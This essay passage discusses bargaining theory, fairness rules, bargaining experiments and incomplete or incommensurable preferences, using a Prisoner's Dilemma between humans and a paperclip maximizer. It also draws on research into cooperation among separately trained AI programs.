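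The paper first tests whether a machine shares its owner's preferences by normalising both utility functions and measuring the distance between them. For this purpose, a rule like variance normalisation has a technical advantage over the zero-one rule. Suppose one agent likes outcome C best, B second and A least. A second agent, its exact opposite, likes A best, B second and C least. A third likes A and B equally and C least, so it disagrees with the first agent less than the second does. The zero-one rule, with its matching measure of distance, puts the second and third agents equally far from the first, while a variance-type rule puts only the exact opposite at the greatest distance.

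Adding the machines' utilities is harder to justify. Sourbut and colleagues accept that a machine may have no welfare, or that we may be unable to find out what its welfare is, so they use Pareto improvements instead. On this view, machines cooperate well if they find changes that each of them prefers. Any outcome that can't be improved for all of them has the highest weighted total of their utilities for some set of weights. Those weights only describe which trade-offs the machines make. They might come from the owners' instructions or from the rate at which one good exchanges for another, and they needn't be fair.

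The weights still matter to the owners. Suppose the humans and the maximizer each hand their move to a machine with exactly their own preferences. The humans' machine assigns 3 to each billion lives, and the maximizer's assigns 1 to each paperclip. If the machines work together to maximize the total, they will let the humans seize alone, for a total of 9, instead of both cooperating, for 8. If *w* should have been 1, they have chosen the wrong outcome, even though both machines are perfectly faithful and cooperate perfectly. Sourbut and colleagues describe this as poor *calibration* between the machines' scales and their owners'. They prove that with faithful and fully capable machines, the owners get an outcome that can't be improved for all of them, but they are sure to get their own highest total only if the scales also match.

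An observer could infer the weights from the machines' choices. If the machines settle on mutual cooperation when they could have arranged any of the four outcomes, they weight one paperclip as equal to somewhere between half a billion and two billion lives. That range would describe how the machines make trade-offs, and it would be equally true if neither of them had any welfare.

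## Dividing the gains from cooperation

Two sides can both want to cooperate and still disagree about how much each should get. This is easy to miss in Yudkowsky's game, because the players have identical payoffs and only one outcome is called cooperation. Suppose instead that the maximizer would get ten paperclips, rather than three, by seizing alone.

| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
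|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives saved; 2 paperclips | 0 lives saved; 10 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives saved; 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives saved; 1 paperclip |

This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. But suppose also that the two sides can make binding agreements, which they couldn't in Yudkowsky's scenario, and can agree to let a lottery decide which side seizes while the other holds back. If the humans win with probability *p*, the lottery saves an average of 3*p* billion people and gives the maximizer an average of 10(1 − *p*) paperclips. Assume for now that both sides care only about these averages.

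With *p* at 70%, the lottery yields 2.1 billion lives and three paperclips. Both sides prefer this to mutual cooperation, so the game is impure in the terms used earlier. With *p* at 75%, it yields 2.25 billion lives and 2.5 paperclips, which both also prefer to mutual cooperation. The humans prefer the 75% lottery and the maximizer prefers the 70% one. The Pareto argument for cooperating can't settle this, because neither lottery is a Pareto improvement on the other.

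### What happens without an agreement

Most rules for choosing between such agreements start from the *disagreement point*, the outcome the parties get if they reach no agreement. Here that is presumably mutual defection, with 1 billion lives saved and 1 paperclip. Neither side will accept less, so *p* must be between one-third and 90%. As *p* rises through this range, lives saved increase from 1 billion to 2.7 billion and paperclips fall from 6.67 to 1.

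Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that a party with little to gain from an agreement has a stronger bargaining position. They imagine moral theories bargaining over the decisions of a person who isn't sure which theory is right. Since theories don't actually negotiate, there may be no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, so somebody has to choose that outcome, called the disagreement point. It could be the worst available result for each theory, the result of letting a randomly chosen theory decide, or the result of doing nothing.

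With real parties, there is usually a fact about what would happen without a deal, but they may not agree on what it is. If the humans and the maximizer reason alike and would both have cooperated anyway, the disagreement point is mutual cooperation. The humans would then refuse any lottery that saved fewer than two billion people on average.

### Rules for dividing the gains

The best-known rule is John Nash's, from 1950. It picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If that point is mutual defection, the product for a lottery is

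(3*p* − 1)(9 − 10*p*),

which is largest when *p* is about 61.7%. The humans then save 1.85 billion people on average and the maximizer gets 3.83 paperclips.

Nash derived the product from four conditions, which Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, set out as follows:

- No other agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- If the parties' positions are symmetrical, they get equal payoffs.
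- Removing possible agreements that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the one they choose.
- Rescaling either party's utilities doesn't change the agreement.

Nash proved that only the product rule meets all four conditions. In this game, we can reach the same answer from the conditions without using the product. We first leave out the agreements that one side would refuse. We then rescale each side's utilities so that the disagreement point is 0 and the best agreement the other side would accept is 1. On these scales, the two sides' payoffs from any of the remaining lotteries add up to 1, so their positions are symmetrical and each must get one half. The humans therefore gain 0.85 billion lives, half of their maximum gain of 1.7 billion, and the maximizer gains 2.83 paperclips, half of its maximum of 5.67. Adding these gains to the disagreement point gives 1.85 billion lives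 and 3.83 paperclips.

The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. Here that fraction is also one half, so the result is the same as Nash's, but the two rules can differ in other games.

Under the philosopher David Gauthier's rule, *minimax relative concession*, each party starts by claiming its largest possible gain. A party's concession is the share of that gain it gives up, and the rule picks the agreement that makes the largest concession as small as possible. Here that agreement is *p* = 61.7%, where each party concedes half, because a higher *p* would make the maximizer concede more and a lower one would make the humans concede more. With two parties, Gauthier's rule always gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

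The *egalitarian solution* makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. In this game, that makes the gains equal, with *p* at about 77%. The humans save 2.31 billion people and the maximizer gets 2.31 paperclips, so each gains 1.31. If we instead count paperclips in boxes of ten, the maximizer's payoffs become 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the gains are equal when *p* is 47.5%. The humans then save only 1.43 billion people and the maximizer gets 5.25 paperclips, or just over half a box. Changing the unit therefore reduces the number of people saved by nearly 900 million. Any division that leaves both sides better off than the disagreement point counts as an equal gain if we choose a suitable unit.

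The *utilitarian solution* is the outcome with the highest total payoff, regardless of the disagreement point. If we count single paperclips, the highest total is 10, when the maximizer seizes alone. If we count boxes of ten, it is 3, when the humans seize alone. In both cases one side would refuse, because it would do better without an agreement.

| Rule | Counting single paperclips | Counting boxes of ten |
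|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 1.85 billion lives; 3.83 paperclips | 1.85 billion lives; 3.83 paperclips |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky and Gauthier** | 1.85 billion lives; 3.83 paperclips | 1.85 billion lives; 3.83 paperclips |
| **Egalitarian** | 2.31 billion lives; 2.31 paperclips | 1.43 billion lives; 5.25 paperclips |
| **Utilitarian** | 0 lives; 10 paperclips | 3 billion lives; 0 paperclips |

The rules in the first two rows pick the same agreement even if each side's utilities are rescaled separately, so they need no exchange rate between lives and paperclips. We can still work one out from the agreement they pick. If a paperclip is worth 0.3 billion lives, the maximizer's gain of 2.83 paperclips is worth 0.85 billion lives, exactly what the humans gain. At that rate every lottery has the same total, so the agreement gives both sides equal gains and achieves the highest total. Like the rates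 from normalisation rules, this rate reflects the options available (three billion lives or ten paperclips), not how much the maximizer cares about a paperclip.

The division depends heavily on the disagreement point. If the two sides would have cooperated even without an agreement, Nash's rule gives the humans 2.2 billion lives and the maximizer 2.67 paperclips. If failing to agree meant that nobody lived and there were no paperclips, the rule would give the humans 1.5 billion lives and the maximizer five paperclips.

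The rules also differ in how they respond when the maximizer has a better opportunity, which is the only change from Yudkowsky's original game to this one. In the original, with the same disagreement point, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all recommend mutual cooperation, which saves two billion people. In the new game, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions save 150 million fewer people than that, while the egalitarian solution, counting single paperclips, saves about 310 million more.

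*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution among the rules under which nobody loses when some outcome becomes more valuable, but this game is a counterexample. The rule only guarantees that a party whose possibilities improve won't lose if the other party's best possible result stays the same. Here, the maximizer's best possible result improved, so the guarantee doesn't cover the other party.

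### Is it unfair to ignore comparisons?

*Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking critique of how a standard textbook presents Nash's solution, argues that the solution brings in comparisons between people "through a back door". The division changes if we replace one bargainer with another whose utility rises differently as their share grows, even if the old and new bargainers both want as much as possible.

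For example, suppose again that the two sides can divide four units of substance S without waste, and that neither side gets any without an agreement. If the humans care only about averages, Nash's rule splits S equally. But with the cautious humans' square-root utilities, the product of the gains is √*x* × (4 − *x*), where *x* is the humans' share. This product is largest when *x* is 1.33, so the humans get a third of the supply and the maximizer gets the rest. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the humans slightly more, 1.53 units.

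Nash's solution does compare the two sides in a sense, because it responds to how quickly each side's gains taper off. But that rate depends only on each side's own preferences over gambles, and rescaling their utilities doesn't change it. The solution doesn't require any claim that one side gains more than the other, so someone who thinks such claims are meaningless can use it consistently.

Caution may well weaken a negotiator, who will settle for a smaller share to avoid the risk of getting nothing. This helps to explain why the cautious side gets less, but it is a poor reason to call the result fair, especially as people are often cautious because a loss would hurt them badly.

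Caution doesn't always hurt the cautious side much, though. In the game with ten paperclips, Nash's rule would give the same cautious humans a 92% chance of mutual cooperation and an 8% chance that the maximizer seizes alone. They would save 1.83 billion people on average, nearly as many as before, but the maximizer's average would fall from 3.83 paperclips to 2.67. Here the maximizer can get more than two paperclips only by persuading the humans to take a risk, whereas in the division of S the humans could accept a smaller share to avoid one.

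The article also objects that the rule takes the disagreement point for granted. In an example from Amartya Sen, unemployed workers accept terrible wages because they would otherwise starve. They gain from the agreement, but that doesn't make it fair. Similarly, the humans in the game with ten paperclips would get less from an agreement if they were worse off without one. If a failure to agree saved nobody instead of a billion people, while the maximizer still got one paperclip, the agreement under Nash's rule would save 1.35 billion people instead of 1.85 billion.

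Comparing the two sides' *gains* doesn't solve this problem. If paperclips are counted singly, the egalitarian rule would also save fewer people, 2.08 billion instead of 2.31 billion. To help the side in the worse position, a rule would have to depend on how well off the two sides are compared with each other, or on whether the disagreement point is itself acceptable.

Some claims of fairness don't depend on utility. In another of the article's examples, two people with identical utility functions are walking on a Greek island when one of them finds $100. Only the other has the passport they need to change it into euros. Nash's rule splits the money equally, but both may think that the finder deserves more, and an exact measure of each person's happiness wouldn't settle whether the finder does.

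These are good objections to Nash's solution as a theory of justice, but they are weaker against the more modest view of it as an agreement that two parties might accept when they share no standard for weighing their interests. Humans who say that lives matter more than paperclips have a strong moral case, but it gives the maximizer no reason to concede anything. If the humans hold out for 2.7 billion lives and the maximizer holds out for 6.67 paperclips, both will defect.

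### What people do when the prizes differ

In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) tested Nash's conditions on 60 male students, who bargained face to face in 30 pairs. Ten pairs had to agree on how to divide a dollar or get none of it, and every pair split it equally. Ten other pairs also split the dollar equally, under a rule that one player couldn't get more than 60 cents.

Nash's rule ignores the 60-cent limit on one player's share, because the limit excludes only agreements that the players wouldn't have chosen without it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule divides the dollar in proportion to the most each player could get, which was 60 cents for one and a dollar for the other, so they should have received 37.5 and 62.5 cents. Every pair again split the dollar equally.

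To test Nash's rule, Nydegger and Owen had the last ten pairs divide 60 poker chips, worth two cents each to one player and one cent each to the other. This is a rescaled version of dividing a dollar, so the rule predicts that each player will get 30 chips, worth 60 cents to one and 30 cents to the other. Instead, all ten pairs gave 20 chips to the player whose chips were worth two cents and 40 to the other, so that each got 40 cents. Nydegger and Owen suggest that people try to compare utilities when they can.

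But the students equalized money, and a dollar may matter much more to one student than to another. To avoid assuming that everyone values money alike, Roth and Malouf had players bargain over lottery tickets in an experiment published in 1979. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a prize and otherwise got nothing. On a scale where nothing is 0 and the prize is 1, a 40% chance has a utility of 0.4, whatever the player's attitude to money or risk. Changing the size of a prize only changes the unit of that player's utility. So if players care only about their own prizes, Nash's rule predicts an equal split of the tickets whatever the prizes are, and whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

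The players sat at separate computer terminals and exchanged typed messages with anonymous partners. When both prizes were $1, neither player did better on average. When one prize was $1.25 and the other was $3.75, and both players knew it, the player with the smaller prize got about 35 percentage points more of the tickets, a split of roughly 67% to 33%. This is more than halfway from an equal split to the 75% to 25% split that would have made their average winnings equal. When players knew only their own prizes, they divided the tickets almost equally. The two groups had only 11 and eight pairs.

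Roth and Malouf followed this with 184 games in which two players bargained over how to divide chips. In some games, each chip was worth one cent to one player and three cents to the other. When both players knew this, the player whose chips were worth one cent got on average 35 to 52 more chips than the other, depending on the game. Of the 41 agreements that left no chips unclaimed, 37 were between an equal division of chips and an equal division of money. When players knew only what their own chips were worth, they again split the chips almost equally.

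In some of the games, one player lost two chips for each extra chip the other received. Rescaling the equal split from the ordinary games would give the players 75 and 37.5 chips. Players who knew only the value of their own chips still tended to take about 50 each. They seem to have compared numbers of chips because they couldn't compare the money each would receive.

Money and chips didn't always have the same effect, however. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a 1981 study in which players divided lottery tickets for prizes stated in chips. Some players knew how many chips the other's prize contained but not what those chips were worth. They split the tickets about equally, as players did when they knew nothing about the other's prize. If people equalized any number they could see, the player with fewer chips should have received more tickets.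 When players knew the prizes' value in money, the split shifted as before. So people seem to compare winnings when they have a familiar measure of them, and otherwise to divide equally whatever they are bargaining over.

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) investigated whose knowledge affected the agreements. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5, so giving 20% of the lottery tickets to the first and 80% to the second would have made their average winnings equal. According to Roth and Schoumaker, the agreements depended mainly on whether the player with the $5 prize knew both prizes. This suggests that players agreed to equal winnings mostly because the one with the $5 prize asked for them, and less often because the other offered them unprompted.

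*Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides about these experiments, gives the percentage of games that ended without an agreement. In half the conditions, both players were told who would know what. In the other half, they were told only that their partner might or might not know their prize.

| Who knew both prizes | Players knew who knew what | Players weren't sure |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 14% | 8% |
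| **Only the $20 player** | 20% | 17% |
| **Only the $5 player** | 19% | 33% |
| **Both** | 17% | 26% |

Players failed to agree more often when they were unsure what the other player knew, but only if the $5 player knew both prizes. This may be because a demand for 80% of the tickets looks greedy to someone who doesn't know the reason for it and can't be sure the other player has one.

Roth and Schoumaker suspected that knowing the prizes matters because it changes what bargainers expect each other to accept. In their experiment, one player's prize was $40 and the other's was $10, and both knew this. For the first 15 of 25 games, some players bargained with a computer without knowing it. In one group, the computer's demands led to the $40 player getting about 20% of the tickets and the $10 player about 80%, which makes their average winnings equal. In another group, they led to equal splits.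 The players then faced one another, and each could see how the other's last five games against the computer had gone. Players with different expectations got different results, so either division could persist once both sides expected it, even though the prizes were the same.

These experiments show that people often bargain by comparing what each side will receive, but it is less clear that they compare utilities. *Nash Bargaining* acknowledges that a ticket's value to a player depends only on that player's own prize if the player cares about nothing else. Someone who dislikes unequal winnings also cares about the other player's prize, and payoffs are supposed to include such concerns. The results therefore count against the joint assumption that players are selfish and follow Nash's rule. The rule might predict behavior better if the payoffs included the players' sense of fairness, but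 the experimenters didn't measure such payoffs.

The humans and the maximizer have no common unit for comparing their winnings, so they are most like the players who knew only their own prizes. Two human parties in that position would probably split substance S equally. But the equal split seems to be a human habit, and the maximizer would follow it only if doing so got it more paperclips.

### Programs with different standards of fairness

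Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when two organisations separately train programs to bargain for them. The organisations may each choose a sensible standard of fairness, but not the same one. In the simplest of their games, the players get nothing unless they pick the same option. One option gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. The first is best under the utilitarian rule, which maximises the total payoff, and the second is best under the egalitarian rule, which maximises the payoff of the worse-off player. A fair coin toss between the two options is best under the Nash rule, which maximises the product of the players' average payoffs, here 3 and 1.5.

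Stastny and colleagues trained programs on repeated versions of this game and three others, one of them the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one method, a form of tit for tat, each program learned to play the way that was best by a given standard, and to punish a partner who seemed to defect from it. The standard was either the total payoff or the total minus a penalty for inequality. In a second method, each program took account of how its partner was learning, and had no explicit standard.

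In the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs trained separately usually cooperated when paired, because there was only one obvious way to cooperate. In the games with several ways to cooperate, separately trained programs did slightly worse than programs trained together if they shared a standard, and much worse if their standards differed. The second method had the same problem, because separate training runs settled on different ways of cooperating.

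In one game, two players collected coins on a grid. They got the highest total payoff by always collecting certain coins together, but this benefited one player more than the other. A program whose objective included a penalty for inequality would let the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin of its own. A program that aimed for the highest total classified some of these moves as defection and punished them, although its partner was only following a different idea of fairness.

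As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each program a list of standards. If the partner seemed to be following a different standard, the program chose again at random from its list. It punished the partner only for moves that looked like real defection. In the simplest game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no standard in common. But a flexible program that meets an inflexible one ends up following the inflexible one's standard. Each organisation therefore has a reason to make its program inflexible, and if both do, the programs again fail to cooperate.

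Two programs could fail in this way even if both were designed to maximize the total, because their designers might have chosen different exchange rates. In the game with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, the first option has the higher total if the second player's unit is worth less than two of the first player's, and the second option does if it is worth more. If one designer sets the rate at 1 and the other sets it at 3, their programs will insist on different options.

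The same problem affects which standards count as reasonable. Stastny and colleagues give an example in which two players can receive either 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, and claim that no impartial standard would rank the second result higher. But if one unit of the second player's payoff were worth more than 14 of the first player's, the second result would have the higher total. Their claim therefore assumes that the payoffs are already on a common scale, though Nash's product is higher for the first result on any scale.

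The programs in these experiments were lookup tables and small neural networks, and they had full information about each other's rewards. The results are now mainly of historical interest as a test of what machines can do, but later work still has to choose a standard for dividing the gains. The Pareto improvements that Sourbut and colleagues look for don't determine the division. Two of the measures in *GT-HarmBench*, the total and Nash's product, can rank outcomes differently. In the game with ten paperclips and no lotteries, the total is highest when only the maximizer seizes, while the product is highest when both sides cooperate.

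## When one side cannot rank its own values

Every rule for dividing the gains from cooperation assumes that each side knows what counts as a gain for itself. The paperclip maximizer always knows, because it has only one goal. Humans have many goals, and a person may have no settled view of how much of one is worth giving up for another.

Suppose that seizing extra substance S would also wipe out all the life in one of two oceans, without harming any people. Some humans would say that a billion lives obviously matter more than an ocean, and a few might say the opposite. Others could not say which matters more, even if they knew exactly what each option involved.

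Each of these people cares about both values but has no exchange rate between them, which is a different problem from lacking a common scale between agents. The rules for normalising utilities don't help much. Setting each value's worst and best results in the game at 0 and 1 would make one ocean worth three billion lives, and people who had no exchange rate before have no reason to accept that one.

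### Law or music

Someone who can't choose between two options may think they are equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz tests this by asking whether a small improvement to one option would settle the choice. In his example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. But a small improvement doesn't seem to settle the choice, so the careers weren't equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Duncan Luce published a similar argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to his co-author Howard Raiffa.

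The same test works for oceans. Suppose some humans can't decide whether to save three billion people and one ocean or two billion people and both oceans. If they thought these options equally good, adding one more person to either would make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they have no exact exchange rate between lives and oceans, and perhaps none at all.

Philosophers disagree about why a person might still be unable to rank two options after one is slightly improved. One possibility is that there is a correct ranking, but the person hasn't worked it out and perhaps never could.

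John Broome thinks the explanation is vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the question. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Broome also has a technical argument that vagueness and incommensurability can't coexist, but it relies on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. A simpler argument is that we already know words like "better" are vague, so if vagueness is enough, we don't need a more mysterious explanation.

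Ruth Chang thinks two things can be *on a par*, a fourth way to compare besides better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. But she doesn't think they are *incomparable*, which would mean nothing positive could be said about how they compare. She imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and Chang thinks such a small difference between neighbours can't turn comparable artists into incomparable ones. So Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

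Chang's argument looks a lot like the old puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that it is persuasive because "comparable with" is vague, although Chang is aware of this danger.

### When seizing costs an ocean

The humans' payoffs in the game with oceans have two parts.

| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
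|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives; 2 oceans (R) | 0 lives; 2 oceans (S) |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives; 1 ocean (T) | 1 billion lives; 1 ocean (P) |

Whatever the maximizer does, seizing saves another billion people but loses an ocean. Humans who can't rank a billion lives against an ocean therefore have no dominant move. They still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and they need no exchange rate between lives and oceans to do so, because mutual cooperation saves more of both.

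Suppose an exchange rate assigns weight *a* to a billion lives and weight 1 − *a* to an ocean.

| | Weighted payoff | *a* = 0.4 | *a* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 + 2*a* | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| **R** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **P** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **S** | 2 − 2*a* | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If *a* is above one half, so that an ocean is worth less than a billion lives, T is greater than R and P is greater than S, and the humans are again in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *a* is below one half, cooperating is their dominant move.

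The humans don't need to know *a* exactly. If they are sure that an ocean is worth less than a billion lives, they face an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they have no idea how much less it is worth. The lack of an exact rate matters only if the rates they find acceptable include some below one half and some above it.

Why those humans are undecided affects what kind of game they are playing. If they just don't know the right rate, they may be in a Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing it. If "better" is vague, it may be indeterminate whether they are in one. If the options are on a par or incomparable, they definitely aren't in one, because neither move dominates.

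A side that cannot rank its own values may also be unable to justify its choice. Some theories of rational choice require an option to be at least as good as every alternative, and neither move meets that standard. Amartya Sen's weaker standard, which he calls *maximization*, requires only that no alternative be better, so both moves meet it. Chang would allow either move if the results were on a par, but thinks that no choice between incomparable options can be objectively rational.

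The maximizer still wants only paperclips, so defecting is still its dominant move. If the humans expect it to defect, they must choose between a billion people and the second ocean, and they can't rank those either.

If the two sides' choices are correlated strongly enough, the humans can choose without an exchange rate between people and oceans. If the maximizer makes the same move as the humans with probability *q*, cooperating saves an average of 2*q* billion people and both oceans, while seizing saves an average of 3 − 2*q* billion people and one ocean. Once *q* reaches 75%, cooperating saves at least as many people as seizing and an extra ocean. This is the same threshold as in the original game for humans who care only about the average number of lives saved. Below it, cooperating saves fewer people but one more ocean, so these humans can't use evidential decision theory to choose.

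### A committee of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that a person might not always be able to decide between two alternatives. They thought a theory that allowed for this would be possible but "more complicated and less satisfactory", and didn't work it out. Aumann developed one in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a result close to what von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested.

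Dubra and colleagues represent an agent's preferences by a set of utility functions instead of one. If *U* is the set, the agent likes gamble *p* at least as much as gamble *q* exactly when

expected utility of *p* ≥ expected utility of *q*, for every utility function in *U*.

The set works like a committee that can rank two gambles only when all its members agree. For the humans, each member could have a different weight *a*. If the weights run from 0.4 to 0.6, the members all prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection but disagree about whether to seize.

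The theorem drops the condition that the agent can rank every pair of gambles. It keeps the conditions that preferences don't form cycles and that mixing the same third gamble into two others doesn't change their order. It also requires continuity, which means that a ranking that holds for every pair in a series of pairs of gambles must also hold for the pair the series approaches. Under these conditions, a suitable committee always exists if the set of possible prizes is sufficiently well behaved.

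A puzzle by Caspar Hare shows what this approach implies. Suppose the humans must choose between two bets on a coin toss. One bet saves three billion people and one ocean on heads, and two billion people and both oceans on tails. The other swaps these results and saves one extra person either way. However the coin lands, the humans can't rank the two bets' results. But the second bet offers the same chances of the same results, plus one more person saved, so every member of the committee votes for it. Hare agrees with the committee. Philosophers who disagree have to deny that only the chances of each result matter.

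Some agents are actual committees, such as the coalitions Dubra and colleagues mention, in which each member has a separate goal. Humanity's decision about substance S might belong to two groups, each with a veto, where one cares only about lives and the other only about oceans. Setting an exchange rate between lives and oceans would then require comparing the two groups, which is the same problem as comparing different agents. The groups could also bargain. *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations* relates games with such payoffs to games in which each player contains factions that bargain.

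### Four equilibria

Lloyd Shapley studied games whose payoffs have several parts, such as "men, ships, money", when nobody can establish the parts' relative worth. *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs* (Shapley 1956, published in a journal in 1959) defines an outcome as a (strong) equilibrium if no player can change their own move and do better in at least one part without doing worse in any other.

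Suppose the maximizer also wants staples, has no exchange rate between staples and paperclips, and gets two staples if it holds back but only one if it seizes. Its payoffs then have the same pattern as the humans'. All four outcomes of the game are equilibria, because a player who changes moves always gains on one goal and loses on the other.

Shapley showed how to find such equilibria by giving each player a weight that sets the exchange rate between its values, solving the resulting ordinary game, and repeating this for every possible pair of weights. If the humans' weight on lives and the maximizer's weight on paperclips are both above one half, both defect. If both weights are below one half, both cooperate. If only one is above one half, that side defects while the other cooperates, so all four outcomes are equilibria.

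The two players may need different weights, even when every ship and every dollar that one gains is one that the other loses. If one cares more about ships and the other more about money, both would welcome a swap of money for ships, so their interests aren't completely opposed. Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, extended the method beyond the finite games that Shapley had studied, with examples of firms that want both profits and sales. She found that a combination of strategies is an equilibrium of a game with incomplete preferences exactly when it is an equilibrium under at least one way of filling in the missing rankings.

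An analysis that allows every outcome isn't much use as a prediction. Gerasimou (2018), in *Dominance-solvable multicriteria games with incomplete preferences*, proposes narrowing the equilibria by repeatedly removing any move that never does better than another move on any part of the payoff and does worse in at least one case. This works in some games, but in this one there are no such moves to remove.

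Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015), in *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*, object that equilibrium is a questionable guide for such players, because a player who can't rank the two moves lacks the reason to prefer the current move that an ordinary equilibrium usually provides. Kokkala and colleagues suggest asking only which moves a player could sensibly choose, given what the others might do. Here both moves qualify. Learning more about a player's preferences can rule out moves but never adds any, and learning that *a* is above one half would rule out cooperation.

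Comparing worst cases doesn't help the humans choose, because they can't rank those either. *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* (2017) develops worst-case estimates for players whose interests are opposed. If we apply that idea here, the humans have to compare the worst result of cooperating, which is no lives and two oceans, with the worst result of seizing, which is one billion lives and one ocean.

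The prospects for cooperation are still better than in the original game. If both sides agreed to cooperate, neither would prefer to break the agreement, even if no one enforced it. But neither would prefer to keep it either, and both might defect and end up with less of everything.

### When seizing saves an ocean

The other half of the Prisoner's Dilemma can fail instead. Suppose the numbers of people have changed, and that if the humans hold back, they must keep their equipment running, which kills all the life in one ocean. If they seize, the ocean survives.

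| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 3 billion lives; 1 ocean (R) | 0 lives; 1 ocean (S) |
| **Humans defect** | 4 billion lives; 2 oceans (T) | 1 billion lives; 2 oceans (P) |

In this case, seizing saves an extra billion people and an extra ocean, whatever the maximizer does. It is therefore dominant at every exchange rate between people and oceans, and even humans with no exchange rate can see that it is. But mutual cooperation saves two billion more people and one fewer ocean than mutual defection, so these humans can't say that it is better.

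If humans put a weight of *a* on lives, mutual cooperation is worth 1 + 2*a* to them and mutual defection is worth 2 − *a*. Mutual cooperation is better if *a* is above one-third, which means that an ocean is worth less than two billion lives. Humans are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if every rate they accept values an ocean below that threshold. If they accept rates on both sides of it, they still have a clear reason to defect, but they are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because when both sides defect, no other outcome is clearly better for both.

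If the maximizer's paperclip payoffs are the same as before, it still prefers mutual cooperation and may say that both sides are making a mistake, but this would be true only of the maximizer. Even if the humans were certain that it would match their move, they would still have to choose between two billion lives and an ocean.

### Lives before oceans

People sometimes call two values incommensurable when one always comes first. The philosopher James Griffin calls this *trumping*, where any amount of one value matters more than any amount of the other. If the humans care about oceans only when two options save equally many people, they can rank every outcome in both games, so they aren't undecided in the way that Raz's lawyer or clarinettist is.

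When seizing costs an ocean, these humans rank the outcomes by the number of people saved, which is three billion for T, two billion for R, one billion for P and none for S. The number of people saved gives the same order when seizing saves an ocean. Both games are therefore Prisoner's Dilemmas for them, and the dominance and Pareto arguments apply as usual.

We can number the four outcomes in order of preference, but no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility fits these humans' choices between gambles. In the earlier game, where seizing means losing an ocean, we suppose they care about the average number of lives saved and use oceans only to break ties. They compare mutual cooperation with a gamble that gives them T with probability *p* and P otherwise. The gamble saves an average of 1 + 2*p* billion people and one ocean.

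- If *p* is below 50%, they choose mutual cooperation because it saves more people.
- If *p* is exactly 50%, they choose mutual cooperation because it saves the same number of people and an extra ocean.
- If *p* is even slightly above 50%, they choose the gamble.

These agents are never indifferent, so they violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. A set of utility functions can't represent their preferences either, because those preferences change abruptly at 50%, which violates the continuity condition.

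No real-valued function can put all their gambles in order. For every average number of lives, there would have to be a gap between the function's value for fewer oceans and its value for more oceans, and these gaps couldn't overlap. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that no other gap contained. But there are more possible averages than fractions, so this is impossible. The game itself isn't affected, because it uses only the order of four outcomes.

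Griffin describes a weaker kind of priority, in which one value comes first only once there is enough of another. Suppose lives come first until two billion people are safe, and oceans come first after that. In the game where seizing means losing an ocean, the humans would prefer mutual cooperation to seizing from a maximizer that cooperates, because both options save at least two billion people. But if the maximizer seized, they would rather seize too and save a billion people than save none. So, like the fair-minded prisoner, they want to match the other side's move.

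### Swaps that lead downhill

A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that someone who has them can agree to a series of changes and end up worse off. Suppose the humans are about to save three billion people and one ocean. They agree to save two billion people and both oceans instead, since they don't consider that worse. Then, for the same reason, they agree to switch to saving 2.9 billion people and one ocean. They would now save 100 million fewer people than under the original plan, and still only one ocean. In the version with careers, the person can pay to return to the original career and start the cycle again.

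One reply is that constant switching defeats the purpose of choosing. A career goes well only if the person stays with it, so the reasons to become a lawyer are also reasons not to keep switching careers. This reply works well for careers but less well for the humans, since saving a person doesn't take the same commitment.

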